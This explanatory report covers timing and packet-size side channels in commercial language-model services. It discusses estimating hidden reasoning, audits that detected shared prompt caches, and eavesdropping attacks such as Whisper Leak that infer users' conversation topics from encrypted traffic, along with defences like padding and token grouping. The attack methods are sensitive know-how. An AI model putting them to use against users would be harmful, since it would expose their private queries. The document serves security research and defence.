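# Timing side channels as evidence of hidden reasoning in deployed language models

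## How an AI service produces an answer and what a user can time

A large language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. It produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Most people use such a model through a company like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which runs it on its own machines and sells access through a chat application or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Between receiving a customer's prompt and returning an answer, the company's system may write thousands of tokens of reasoning, search the web or pass the question to a different model, and the customer sees little or none of this.

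Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, give three reasons why providers hide this work. Raw reasoning is long and full of false starts, so it could overwhelm users. It could also help competitors copy the service and help attackers get round its safeguards. A company that shows only the final answer can also swap the models, prompts and tools behind it without changing the product. Sun and colleagues also found that four OpenAI models of that period produced between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens for every token of the answer.

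Hidden reasoning takes time, and any user can time an answer. Security researchers call this a side channel, meaning that information leaks through a by-product of computing, such as the time taken or the size of a data packet, rather than through the output itself. Many other factors also contribute to the delay, and whether a user can learn anything reliable from it depends on them.

### From request to last token

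When a user sends a question through an API, the request crosses the internet to the provider, where software assigns it to a machine. It may wait in a queue until that machine is free. The machine checks whether it has stored results from processing the start of the prompt before. The model then processes the whole prompt, a step called prefill, and produces tokens one after another, a step called decode. The first token travels back to the user. Epoch AI, a research group that timed several commercial models in 2026, includes all of these steps in the delay it measured.

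That delay is the time to first token, the interval between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Usage varies slightly. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* uses "time to first token" for the wait until the first token of any kind, including a reasoning token if the provider returns those, and "time to first answer token" for the wait until the answer begins. The wait for the answer is the relevant measure when looking for hidden reasoning.

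A model can process a prompt's tokens in parallel during prefill, because they are all available at the start, but it has to generate new tokens one at a time during decode, because each depends on the ones before it. A short prompt therefore adds very little prefill time. Adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt for Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, added about 0.13 seconds in Epoch AI's measurements. Very long prompts can take much longer. With reasoning switched off, the curve Epoch AI fitted for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives roughly 1.2 seconds for 50,000 tokens and 18 seconds for 850,000. A long delay can therefore occur without any reasoning, but users know how long their prompts are, so prefill is the easiest part of the delay to allow for.

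When the model writes out hidden reasoning, it produces the tokens one by one through ordinary decode, as it does for the answer, but the provider withholds them. If the model calls a tool, such as a web search, it stops producing text until the result comes back, then processes the result and continues. The provider usually streams the answer, sending tokens singly or in small groups as the model produces them. The gap between successive tokens or groups is the inter-token time. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Opus 5 produces 52.8 tokens a second, or one every 19 milliseconds, and has a fast mode at about 2.5 times that speed.

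OpenAI says that its reasoning models can write visible text before and between stretches of reasoning. It advises developers who want a quick first response to ask for a short preamble, after which the deeper reasoning continues. The first visible token then arrives early, and the hidden reasoning causes a pause in the middle of the stream, which a user who timed only the start would miss. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its guide to reasoning in the Claude models, explains that developers can receive a summary of the reasoning or leave it out, and that leaving it out lets the answer start sooner because the server doesn't have to stream the summary first. The model does the same reasoning in both cases.

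### Why the same work can take different times

The way providers run their machines shifts all of these times for reasons unrelated to any one question. The most basic reason is batching, in which a machine processes many customers' requests together. This uses the hardware better, but each request in a large batch tends to get its tokens more slowly. Artificial Analysis, which ranks providers by speed, forbids them to run its test requests in smaller batches than ordinary customers get, because that would make each request faster. SemiAnalysis' *Time to first token* explains that the prefill of one request can also compete with the decode of others, and that an overloaded scheduler adds queueing even when the model's own computation has not changed. The same question with the same hidden work may therefore take longer at a busy hour.

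Prompt caching, by contrast, shortens response times and seems to make them more consistent. The provider stores the work done on a prompt, so a later prompt with the same beginning skips that part of prefill. Epoch AI got erratic times in early runs on Claude with caching off, so it added an identical opening of about 2,050 tokens to every request. For Sonnet 5 at a length of 100,000 tokens, the typical distance of a measurement from the median then fell from 0.318 to 0.136 seconds. Epoch AI suspects that the shared opening led the provider to send the requests to the same machines, but it did not establish this.

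Caching can also mislead anyone who times the same question at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that tells a model how much to reason. Anthropic writes the effort level into the prompt itself and warns developers to assume that most changes to it clear the cache. If the prompt is long, the high-effort request may be slower partly because the machine has to process the prompt from scratch.

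Speculative decoding makes tokens arrive in uneven bunches. A small, fast model or some other faster method drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks the draft in one step. Several tokens come out together when the draft is right, but only one, supplied by the large model, when it is wrong. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that this makes generation two to five times as fast as normal. The pattern of bunches depends on how predictable the text is. Artificial Analysis varies its test prompts because output speed changes with the type of output. A user can measure the speed of the visible answer, but the hidden reasoning is a different sort of text and may not have been generated at the same rate.

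### Four things the user does not see

"Hidden reasoning" means any reasoning that a service does without showing it to the user, and a service may hide other things too. It helps to distinguish written reasoning that the provider withholds or summarises, tool calls, routing to another model, and computation inside the network that produces no text. Providers disclose quite different amounts about each.

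The companies disclose most about written reasoning, also called chain of thought. OpenAI hides the raw tokens, which may run from a few hundred to tens of thousands for one request, but it reports their exact number and supplies a summary if the developer asks for one. A sample record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a June 2026 version of its guide, lists 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 output tokens. Anthropic also offers no setting that returns the raw text. It has a different model write the summaries, and on its newer models the summary field is empty unless the developer opts in. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for the Gemini models, with optional summaries and a count of "thought" tokens. All three companies charge for the full hidden reasoning, regardless of how much of it they show.

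All three also send out the reasoning in encrypted form. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green, examines these encrypted blocks. They exist because a provider's server often keeps no memory of a conversation between requests, so the customer's software has to send the transcript back each time. The encrypted block lets the software return the model's earlier reasoning without being able to read or alter it. Green observed that a block's length varies with the amount of reasoning, so a user can roughly gauge the hidden work without timing anything. The presence of a block is less informative. Google always includes one, even when the model has hardly reasoned, whereas Anthropic includes none if the model skips reasoning on a simple request.

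Developers who use an API thus have two measures of written reasoning, a count and a block length. Both are better than timing the response if the developers trust the company that supplies them. A person typing into a chat window may have neither, but Green points out that they can still time the response.

Tool calls leave less evidence. Some tools run on the customer's own computer, where the customer can observe them, but others run on the provider's side. The sample response in Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje*, a page of its API reference, includes the number of web searches and web pages fetched, but no field for how long they took. The models may also reason between tool calls, so a single long gap can include both reasoning and the time a tool takes to run. Anthropic tells developers who ask for progress notes between tool calls to expect one such gap, a pause of several seconds before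 each note.

Routing means that software, called a router, decides which model or which mode of a model handles a request. Providers can do this openly. When Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, 9% of the tasks triggered the model's safety guardrails, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered those instead. API responses normally include the name of a model, and Anthropic's also list the service tier and whether the request ran in standard or fast mode. Sun and colleagues worry that a provider could quietly substitute a cheaper model. The name in the response doesn't protect users against this, because the provider fills it in.

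Providers' usage records count tokens, so they don't measure computation that produces no text. Every model does some computation inside the network for each token it writes, and in most designs the amount is about the same each time. A model with recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, could do more computation without writing more tokens. This would increase the time per token but leave the reasoning-token count unchanged. Users therefore have no count of this kind of hidden reasoning to use instead of timing.

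### Two observers

Either the user or a network observer could time an answer. The user sees the decrypted answer, chooses the prompt, can repeat it as often as they can afford, and with an API also gets the usage record. A network observer sits somewhere along the connection, for instance at an internet provider or a compromised router. The observer can record the sizes and arrival times of encrypted packets but cannot read them or choose what the user asks.

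The network observer wants to learn the user's secrets, such as the subject of a conversation, while the user wants to learn what the provider's service did before it answered. Most published attacks concern the network observer, and their success rates do not carry over to the user's question, as the attack by Wei and colleagues shows. Their network attacker recorded the packet patterns of known medical questions, trained a classifier on the recordings, and then matched an unknown question against them. They relied on packet sizes because arrival times are much more exposed to noise from network congestion and server load.

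A user who wants to detect hidden reasoning has a harder time finding recordings to match against. The natural reference would be the same model with reasoning switched off, but several of the newest models don't offer that option. OpenAI rejects requests to set reasoning effort to "none" on GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic does not let users disable thinking on Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2. For these models, the user can only compare recordings made at higher and lower levels of reasoning.

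### The timing sum

Put together, the stages give a simple sum for an answer that begins after the hidden work has finished:

time to first token ≈ network + queue + prefill + (hidden tokens × time per token) + tool time

Routing has no separate term here. It mostly affects timing through the other terms, because models differ in prefill speed and time per token. Computation without text also affects the time per token.

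The number of reasoning tokens and the output speed give a tolerably good estimate of the wait for a reasoning model's answer. Artificial Analysis estimated the wait this way until November 2026, using average token counts, and now times each request. Hidden reasoning can make the wait much longer. In figures from a conference talk (AI Engineer, 2025), a full response from GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, took a median of 4.7 seconds, while o4-mini at high reasoning effort took over 40 seconds on the same workload, a difference large enough to notice without careful statistics.

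A user cannot determine what caused a delay from its length alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a service produces 50 tokens a second and a user waits 20 seconds for the answer to begin, ignoring the second or so that the network and a short prompt might need. The service could have spent that time generating 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens, or the delay could have come from a 20-second queue with no hidden reasoning, or from a slow web search. It could also have come from a mixture, such as 400 hidden tokens (8 seconds), 5 seconds in the queue and a 7-second search. If the provider ran the hidden reasoning in a mode 2.5 times as fast, the service could have generated 2,500 hidden tokens in the same 20 seconds.

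More information narrows down the possible explanations for the delay, but much of it comes from the company under examination. If the usage record lists 1,000 reasoning tokens, the 20 seconds in the illustration are fully explained. This match gives some support to the count, but less than it seems to, because a record of 400 tokens would also have been consistent with the measured time if the server was busy and the search was slow.

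People draw three different conclusions from this signal. Some think timing is usable evidence, because hidden work takes time and a careful user can separate that time from the rest. Others see timing mainly as a privacy leak, which providers should close before eavesdroppers learn more from it. The most sceptical think timing proves little about what a service did, because the provider controls the queue, the speed and the stream, and can change any of them without telling anyone.

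## The case that response times show what a service did

People who regard timing as usable evidence can point to researchers who timed commercial services from outside and learned things the companies had not published. Most of this work concerns prompt caching, in which a service stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it. The Stanford University study *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 API providers in September and early October 2024 to learn which ones cached prompts and which customers shared a cache. If customers shared a cache, one could send a guess at another's prompt and infer from a fast response that another customer had recently sent text with the same beginning.

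### The Stanford audit

The auditors compared 250 response times from attempted cache hits with 250 from misses, collected in random order. For an attempted hit, one account sent a prompt one, five or 25 times, and then a second account sent a prompt with the same beginning and timed the response. For a miss, the second account sent a prompt that nobody had sent before. Every prompt was a string of 5,000 random letters separated by spaces, so all the prompts had the same length in tokens, and the chance that two unrelated prompts would share even their first 15 tokens was below 1 in 10²⁵. The auditors limited each answer to one token, so the total response time was also the time to first token.

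Gu and colleagues' null hypothesis was that the provider did not cache prompts, so the first account's prompts could not affect how quickly the second account got an answer. In that case, both procedures send a random prompt that the service treats as new, and the two sets of response times have the same distribution. They checked this with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of responses in each set that arrived within any given time and takes the largest gap between the two shares. They counted only gaps in which the supposed hits were faster. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the provider does not cache. They reported caching only if the p-value was below 10⁻⁸, and used a stricter threshold when they ran several tests on one service.

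The auditors didn't know, or need to know, how long a request spent on the network, in a queue or in prefill. Those delays affected both sets, and because the order was random, a busy spell on the server was as likely to slow a hit as a miss. The only systematic difference was whether the service had already processed the beginning of the prompt, which the auditors controlled through their own earlier requests. If the times differ by more than chance would explain, the service must have kept something from the earlier prompt. A comparison like this, in which the investigator varies one thing and equalises or randomises the rest, is called a controlled contrast.

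The audit detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared a cache. OpenAI's shared cache was for text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation. For Claude 3 Haiku, the p-value was 1.7 × 10⁻³¹ for two users in the same organisation and never below 0.24 for users in different ones. Both companies' documentation described this arrangement, so the method was correct in two cases that the auditors could check.

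When OpenAI announced prompt caching in 2024, it said that organisations did not share caches. That was true of GPT-4o mini, but at about the same time organisations did share a cache for the embedding model. The announcement may not have been about embedding models. Either way, a customer could not have learned from it how the embedding model treated their text, but could have found out with a timing test that cost a few dollars.

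The tiny p-values come from combining hundreds of responses, and a single response is much weaker evidence. For most services, response times separated hits from misses with a score of about 0.8, where guessing scores about 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. The scores fell towards 0.5 as the prompts got very short.

Finding no difference in response times was also weak evidence that a service did not cache prompts. A test of OpenAI's embedding model missed cache sharing between organisations when the first account sent its prompt once or five times (p-values between 0.08 and 0.41), but detected it when the account sent the prompt 25 times (p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹). Gu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI ran several servers with separate caches, so a few requests would have stored the prompt in too few of them for the test to detect the sharing.

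Timing also revealed part of the embedding model's design, which OpenAI had not published. In a decoder-only Transformer, the design of nearly all chat models, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so a service can reuse its stored work on the beginning of a prompt when the ending changes. In the other common design for embedding models, each token draws on the whole text, so a new ending changes the work on the beginning and the service cannot reuse it. The auditors got cache hits between prompts with the same beginning and different endings. The output changed when the ending did, so the service was not just returning a stored result. The auditors inferred that text-embedding-3-small is decoder-only, assuming that it is a Transformer.

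The outputs also supported the timing evidence. When the auditors sent one prompt 25 times, a few responses took about 0.035 seconds instead of the usual 0.09, and the numbers in these fast responses differed very slightly from those in the rest. The auditors suspect that OpenAI stored the cached work at lower numerical precision.

The researchers told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out.

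### Response time and the length of an answer

A cache hit shortens prefill, but *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) studied decode, the stage that produces both the answer and any written reasoning. Total response time should grow with the number of output tokens. When the researchers ran four open models on their own machine, the correlation between response time and token count was at least 0.987 for each model, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

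They used this to infer things about answers they could not read. In translation, some languages need more tokens than others for the same amount of text. Someone who knows the length of the encrypted text and estimates the token count from the response time can guess the target language. The researchers hosted three translation models on Amazon's servers in Oregon and timed them from Ohio. After observing 50 requests for each language, they identified the target language from among nine or twelve with an average precision of 76% to 83%, depending on the model. Guesses of Chinese and Russian were always right, but guesses of Spanish on one model were right only 52% of the time.

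In the classification experiments, a model sorted a text into one of two categories and explained its choice. The explanations for one category tended to be longer, so the response time was a clue to the category. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 79.7% for Google's open model Gemma2-9B, where guessing would give 50%. The averages over all twelve tasks were between 71.9% and 75.8%, depending on the number of worked examples in the prompt. Against GPT-4o, which they could reach only over the internet, the success rate was 74.7%.

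These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The attacker knew which task the model was doing and had already sent it 200 texts to learn how the length of the explanation varied with the result. The worked examples had explanations of unequal length, which widened the gap between the categories. When the explanations were of equal length, the average for Gemma2-9B was only 63% to 67%, even for an attacker who knew the exact token count. The open models also handled one request at a time, so no other customer's work interfered.

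On GPT-4o, other customers' work probably interfered, and the correlation between time and token count fell to 0.370, so token count accounted for about 14% of the variation in response times. The time per token varied more than twofold, much more than the network delay did. Zhang and colleagues accounted for this by sending test requests every minute to measure the server's current speed. This helped most on the day when conditions were least stable.

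The low correlation may understate what timing can show about hidden reasoning. Explanations of a few sentences probably differ in length by tens of tokens, whereas hidden reasoning is often far longer than that, so the same noise would matter less. The experiment also used GPT-4o, which is several generations behind OpenAI's current models and did not write out hidden reasoning before answering. On a model that does, the total time depends on both hidden and visible tokens, so an attacker could not infer the answer's length from it as directly.

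### What has changed since 2024

On 29 August 2024, a few weeks before the Stanford audit, Song, Pang and colleagues looked for caching with a simpler method, described in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024). They sent each service a request and then repeated it several times. The repeats came back faster at seven of eleven services, including Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, usually by several hundred milliseconds. Longer requests took longer on the first attempt but not on the repeats, as expected with caching. The study also lists Azure OpenAI as supporting a semantic cache, which stores whole answers and returns them for questions with similar meanings, but it bases this on Azure's documentation, not on timing.

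This contrast is weaker than the Stanford one. The first request always came before the repeats, so anything else that speeds up later requests, such as an already open connection, could contribute to the gap. Repeating one's own request also doesn't show that strangers share a cache. Still, the two studies agree on six of the seven providers both tested.

Two studies disagree on whether cache hits shorten DeepSeek's response times. Song and colleagues found a clear gap between hits and misses. They also built a document-summarising application on DeepSeek's API and counted any response under two seconds as a cache hit. This let them tell which documents another user had uploaded, with 89% accuracy and a 5% false positive rate. Gu and colleagues found no timing difference (p = 0.75), although DeepSeek's usage records confirmed that their requests were hitting the cache. DeepSeek may have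 changed its service in the weeks between the two studies. Song and colleagues' documents, at 12,000 to 24,000 tokens, were also much longer than Gu and colleagues' prompts, which would make the time saved easier to notice.

OpenAI's timing signal also faded, and by late December 2024 Song and colleagues no longer saw a stable gap for GPT-4o mini, though the API still reported cached tokens. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran a version of the Stanford audit in November and December 2025. The table compares the tests in which a single account tried to hit its own cache. The two studies used different models for Fireworks and Groq, which host other developers' models.

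| Provider | Timing in 2024 (Gu and colleagues) | Timing in late 2025 (Fahey) | Cached tokens in the usage record, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o mini) | Hits faster, p = 9.5 × 10⁻²⁷ | No significant difference, p = 0.13 | Yes |
| Fireworks | Hits faster, p = 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Hits faster, p = 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | No |
| Groq | No significant difference, p = 0.41 | Hits slower, p = 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | Yes |

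The Groq result shows that a p-value establishes little by itself. Hits took 0.77 seconds on average and misses 0.46, although caching should make hits faster. Neither chance nor the time saved by caching explains the difference well. Fahey measured the miss before the hit in every pair, so the order of the requests may have affected their times.

None of the three providers shared caches between accounts when Fahey used them directly. Sharing did occur through OpenRouter, a relay that passes many users' requests to providers under its own account. At Fireworks, timing was the only evidence of this sharing, but an average gap of 0.04 seconds was enough to detect it (p = 4.1 × 10⁻¹⁵). The sharing stopped when users supplied their own provider accounts.

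Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, object that this last comparison changed other things along with the account, including capacity, scheduling and routing. They tested relays by changing one component at a time and used the providers' counts of cached tokens instead of timing. In one set of trials, a customer's request reused another customer's cached work in all five trials when both reached the provider under the same account and label, and in none of five when the accounts differed. They also had the original customer repeat the prompt each time, because a count of zero could otherwise mean either that the provider keeps customers apart or that it never stored the prompt. The reasoning is the same as in the Stanford audit, but a count is easier to interpret than a distribution of delays.

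The leaks of 2024 therefore mostly no longer affect customers who deal with these providers directly. OpenAI's current guide to prompt caching says that organisations do not share caches. According to *KeyPooling*, Anthropic separates customers more finely, by workspace within an organisation. Anthropic also directs developers to the usage record to see whether it cached a prompt, so they don't need to time the response. OpenAI's count, however, records what the customer paid for, and OpenAI warns that a request which qualifies for the cached price may not have reused any stored work or run any faster.

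### From caching to hidden reasoning

Hidden reasoning should be much easier to notice than caching if only the size of the delay matters. Fahey detected a gap of 0.04 seconds with 250 pairs of requests, while hidden reasoning can add tens of seconds. Showing what caused the delay is the difficult part.

An auditor can test whether a provider caches without knowing anything else about the service, because if it doesn't, two sets of response times will have the same distribution. A user usually can't test whether a service reasoned before answering in the same way, because they have no second set of times to compare. A fair comparison would need the same model to answer the same question without reasoning, on equally busy machines, and several of the newest models don't allow that. The user could compare against an easier question, but a harder question may also trigger a web search or lead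 a router to choose a larger model, so a longer wait would show that something extra had happened but not that it was reasoning.

Reference measurements from other systems can partly replace a controlled contrast, at a considerable cost in accuracy. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, tried to estimate a model's number of layers from its response times to long prompts. They assumed that

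T ≈ β × L × ℓ² × d + α

where T is the time to first token, L the number of layers, ℓ the length of the prompt and d the width of the model's internal representation. The constants β and α come from timing other models whose design is public. β depends on the hardware, the serving software and the numerical precision, so an estimate for an unknown service is only as good as the assumption that it runs much like the reference models. Even with d known exactly, the estimates of layers and total size were off by about 50% on average for models with at least three billion parameters. A model with 40 layers could easily come out as having 20 or 60. One family of models, Qwen 3.5, needed a different β from the rest, and Ellis and colleagues have not tested the method across varied serving environments.

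Zhang and colleagues could learn how long each kind of answer took because they knew the right answers for their practice requests. To estimate hidden reasoning in the same way, users would need to know how much reasoning the model really did on their practice requests, and the only figure they normally have is the provider's own reasoning-token count. If they calibrate their timings against that count, they can't then use the timings as independent evidence that the provider reported the count honestly.

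An ordinary response time doesn't rule out hidden activity, either. The auditors' timing tests detected no prompt caching at DeepSeek in 2024 or OpenAI in 2025, although both were caching prompts at the time. A provider could also hide its caching deliberately. *Mirage* (2026) describes a defence that answers from the cache but delays the response until its timing looks like that of a cache miss.

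Some models let users switch reasoning off, so response times can be compared with the setting on and off. A large difference would be good evidence that the setting changes how much work the service does. This evidence would be weaker than the Stanford contrast, because Gu and colleagues created the difference between their two sets of requests themselves, by choosing whether to send a prompt beforehand. A user who switches reasoning off relies on the provider's software to do it, and if the model keeps reasoning inside the network without writing anything out, the times recorded with the setting off will include that reasoning too.

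## The case that timing leaks should be closed to protect users

Security researchers warn that the same measurements can threaten users' privacy. In the caching studies, one customer could infer from a fast response what another had recently sent. Someone who watches a user's encrypted connection can sometimes learn more, including the subject of the conversation. Microsoft, whose researchers published one such attack in November 2025, worries about people under oppressive governments who ask a chatbot about protests, elections or banned material over a network the government can monitor. On this view, providers should fix timing leaks even if outsiders lose a way to study the service.

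The attacks use packet sizes, arrival times or both. Most of the strongest results come from packet sizes, which a provider can hide without changing the timings an auditor measures.

### Reading token lengths

One of the first attacks on AI assistants used the lengths of tokens rather than their timing. Encryption hides the content of a message but adds only a fixed amount to its length, so when a service sends each token separately, an eavesdropper can work out how many characters it has. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, trained a language model to turn sequences of token lengths back into English. Lengths alone leave many possibilities open. By their count, a sentence with just two unknown nouns, one of four letters and one of five, has 795,600 grammatical completions. But AI assistants write in a predictable style, which the attackers' model had learned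 from more than 500,000 GPT-4 answers. When trained on ordinary text instead, the model succeeded only 5% of the time.

Weiss and colleagues report that they accurately reconstructed 27% of the first segments of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%. A first segment is roughly the first sentence, where assistants tend to use stock phrases. For whole responses, the figures were 9% and 38%. The 53% rate for first segments fell to 28% for topics outside the training data, and to 18% on OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

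The test for inferring a topic was also lenient. The researchers counted a reconstruction as a success if its similarity to the original scored above 0.5, a threshold they took from a survey in which 100 people judged 50 reconstructed sentences. One passing reconstruction turned a sentence about alcohol and the liver into one about alcohol and sleep. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about alcohol but got the medical problem wrong.

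### Timing the shortcuts

Speculative decoding and similar techniques speed up predictable text more than unpredictable text. In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) tested whether OpenAI used such a technique by comparing how long GPT-4 took to produce 100 tokens on easy requests, such as counting to 100, and on hard ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 release was equally fast on both. A later preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on them. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which technique OpenAI had adopted, but they had in effect audited a closed service by detecting an internal change from its response times.

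In the remaining experiments, an eavesdropper watching packet timing on open models could tell conversations about medical problems from conversations about coding in 89.5% to 99.8% of cases after ten messages, depending on the technique. With GPT-3.5, the eavesdropper could tell a request for the first 50 numbers from a request for 50 random numbers with 94.7% accuracy. The attack on Claude 3 Opus at first succeeded only 60% of the time because the service sometimes sent several tokens in one packet, but accuracy rose to 100% when Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to correct for this. On the ChatGPT website, an attack that used both timing and packet sizes told medical questions from programming ones with about 80% accuracy and identified the right language out of ten about half the time.

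Carlini and Nasr acknowledge that choosing between two known requests is much easier than working out what a stranger is discussing. Some of their timing patterns also went out of date. Over a month, the attack on Claude kept working, the attack on GPT-4 gradually weakened, and the attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly became no better than guessing, presumably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model. An auditor who compares this month's response times with last month's has the same problem.

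In Wei and colleagues' attack on speculative decoding, packets were larger when the model had accepted more drafted tokens at once. The attacker had to identify which of 50 medical questions a user had asked, so guessing would succeed 2% of the time. The best accuracy was close to 100% for REST, which drafts text by looking up earlier conversations, 95% for BiLD, which uses a small model, and 92% for LADE and 78% for EAGLE, which both draft from the main model's own work. The frequently cited figure of over 90% therefore holds for three of the four schemes, and for BiLD and LADE only when the model's answers varied little between runs. With the most varied answers, accuracy against EAGLE fell to 24%. When users rephrased the questions, the attacker identified at best about 20% of them under BiLD and LADE, and 43% under REST.

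The same study tested timing alone on a server more than 1,500 miles away. Timing identified at most 14.4% of the questions, and 6.4% when Wei and colleagues simulated a busy server. Packet sizes identified 77.6% in both conditions. These results suggest that fine differences in timing are easily lost on a busy server. They are consistent with the findings of Carlini and Nasr, whose classifiers mostly chose between two options rather than fifty. Most later attacks combine timing and packet size. Soleimani, Jia and colleagues (2025) used both to predict private attributes of users in medical and financial applications, with 71% to 92% accuracy on an open-source service and 50% to 90% on ChatGPT.

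### Finding one conversation in ten thousand

An eavesdropper on a real network may want to find the few people discussing one subject among thousands discussing other things, usually without a short list of possible questions. To test whether this can be done, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, sent 28 commercial models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each up to 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations using packet sizes and arrival times.

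The precision of such a classifier is the share of flagged conversations that really are about the topic, and its recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. A more lenient classifier catches more of these conversations but also flags more by mistake. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarises precision across all levels of recall. A score of 100% means that the classifier can flag every conversation about the topic without a false alarm, and McDonald and Bar Or put the score for guessing at about 50%. They write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their tabulated results show only 12. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite.

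Classifiers that used only timing averaged about 71%, compared with 93% to 97% for those that used only size. But for Google's Gemini models, timing alone did slightly better than size alone. These models sent between 18 and 56 tokens at a time on average, which hides the length of each token.

A classifier with a high AUPRC can still be useless for surveillance if the topic is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is about money laundering and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every real case. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results to a ratio of 10,000 unrelated conversations to each target conversation. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a threshold that caught 5% to 20% of the targets. An eavesdropper would miss most of the people asking about money laundering but could be confident about the ones they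 flagged.

Microsoft cautions that these are projections from limited data. For four models, projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the classifier has to catch half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations, a fifth of those collected, would produce exactly this drop. A precision of 100% apparently means that the classifier raised no false alarms in a test of roughly that size, which is too small to show that it would raise none in 10,000 conversations. However, the attack improved with more training data, and a real eavesdropper might observe many conversations by the same person.

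Later work has extended the attacks to broader questions. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models that they ran themselves. They could tell which of six kinds of prompt a user had sent, such as a maths problem or a request for a summary, with 76.7% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing.

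### Padding, grouping and dummy data

A provider can disguise its traffic by padding packets with meaningless characters, so that their size no longer matches the length of the text inside. It can also hold tokens back and send them in groups, which gives an observer fewer and coarser measurements, or mix dummy packets with the real ones.

The table shows how well these defences worked. The results from McDonald and Bar Or are AUPRC scores for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly exposed and hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk. The results from Wei and colleagues are the share of 50 questions that the attacker identified under REST, the most exposed of their schemes. The two sets of percentages are not comparable.

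| Defence | Study | Attack without the defence | Attack with the defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each token | McDonald and Bar Or | 97.5% | 92.9% | A little more data |
| Groups of five tokens | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Dummy packets | McDonald and Bar Or | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the data |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 27% | Packets about 8 times as large |
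| Padding to a fixed 1,024 bytes | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 2% | Packets about 230 times as large |
| Grouping over 20 rounds of drafting | Wei and colleagues | 100% | 52% | Longer gaps between pieces of text |

Fixed-size padding was the only defense that made an attack no better than guessing, and that attack relied on packet sizes. To remove the timing signal, Carlini and Nasr propose sending one token at fixed intervals, with an empty message whenever no token is ready. A 10-millisecond interval would add almost no delay but increase the data sent by 50% to 300%. An 80-millisecond interval would increase the data by less than 10% but delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds. They expect this method to stop their attacks completely.

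Providers have mostly chosen random padding. Weiss and colleagues contacted the affected companies in February 2024, and most had patched their systems within a month. Cloudflare, which hosts other developers' models, added random padding. Perplexity, WriteSonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not reply to repeated messages over six weeks. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while others declined or never answered. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already grouping tokens, probably to reduce network traffic or screen updates rather than to protect privacy.

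Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure, its cloud service, no longer practical, although padding only reduced the AUPRC from 97.5% to 92.9%. Even a drop that small can matter when targets are rare. In the Whisper Leak results, with 10,000 non-targets for every target, every model that scored 97% or more kept a projected precision of 100% while the classifier caught a fifth of the targets. For models that scored below 94%, projected precision was already 4% or less when it had caught a tenth. A difference of a few points in AUPRC can therefore determine whether the attack is usable for surveillance. Still, Microsoft is judging its own product, and McDonald and Bar Or accept that better attacks could change the conclusion.

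Padding by a model provider also fails to protect many of the people who use its models. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one, the providers' own chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Many other applications receive a model's answer through an API and pass it on to their users. Even if the provider pads the traffic to the application's server, the server removes the padding and typically sends the text on one token at a time. An eavesdropper near the user then sees the unpadded traffic.

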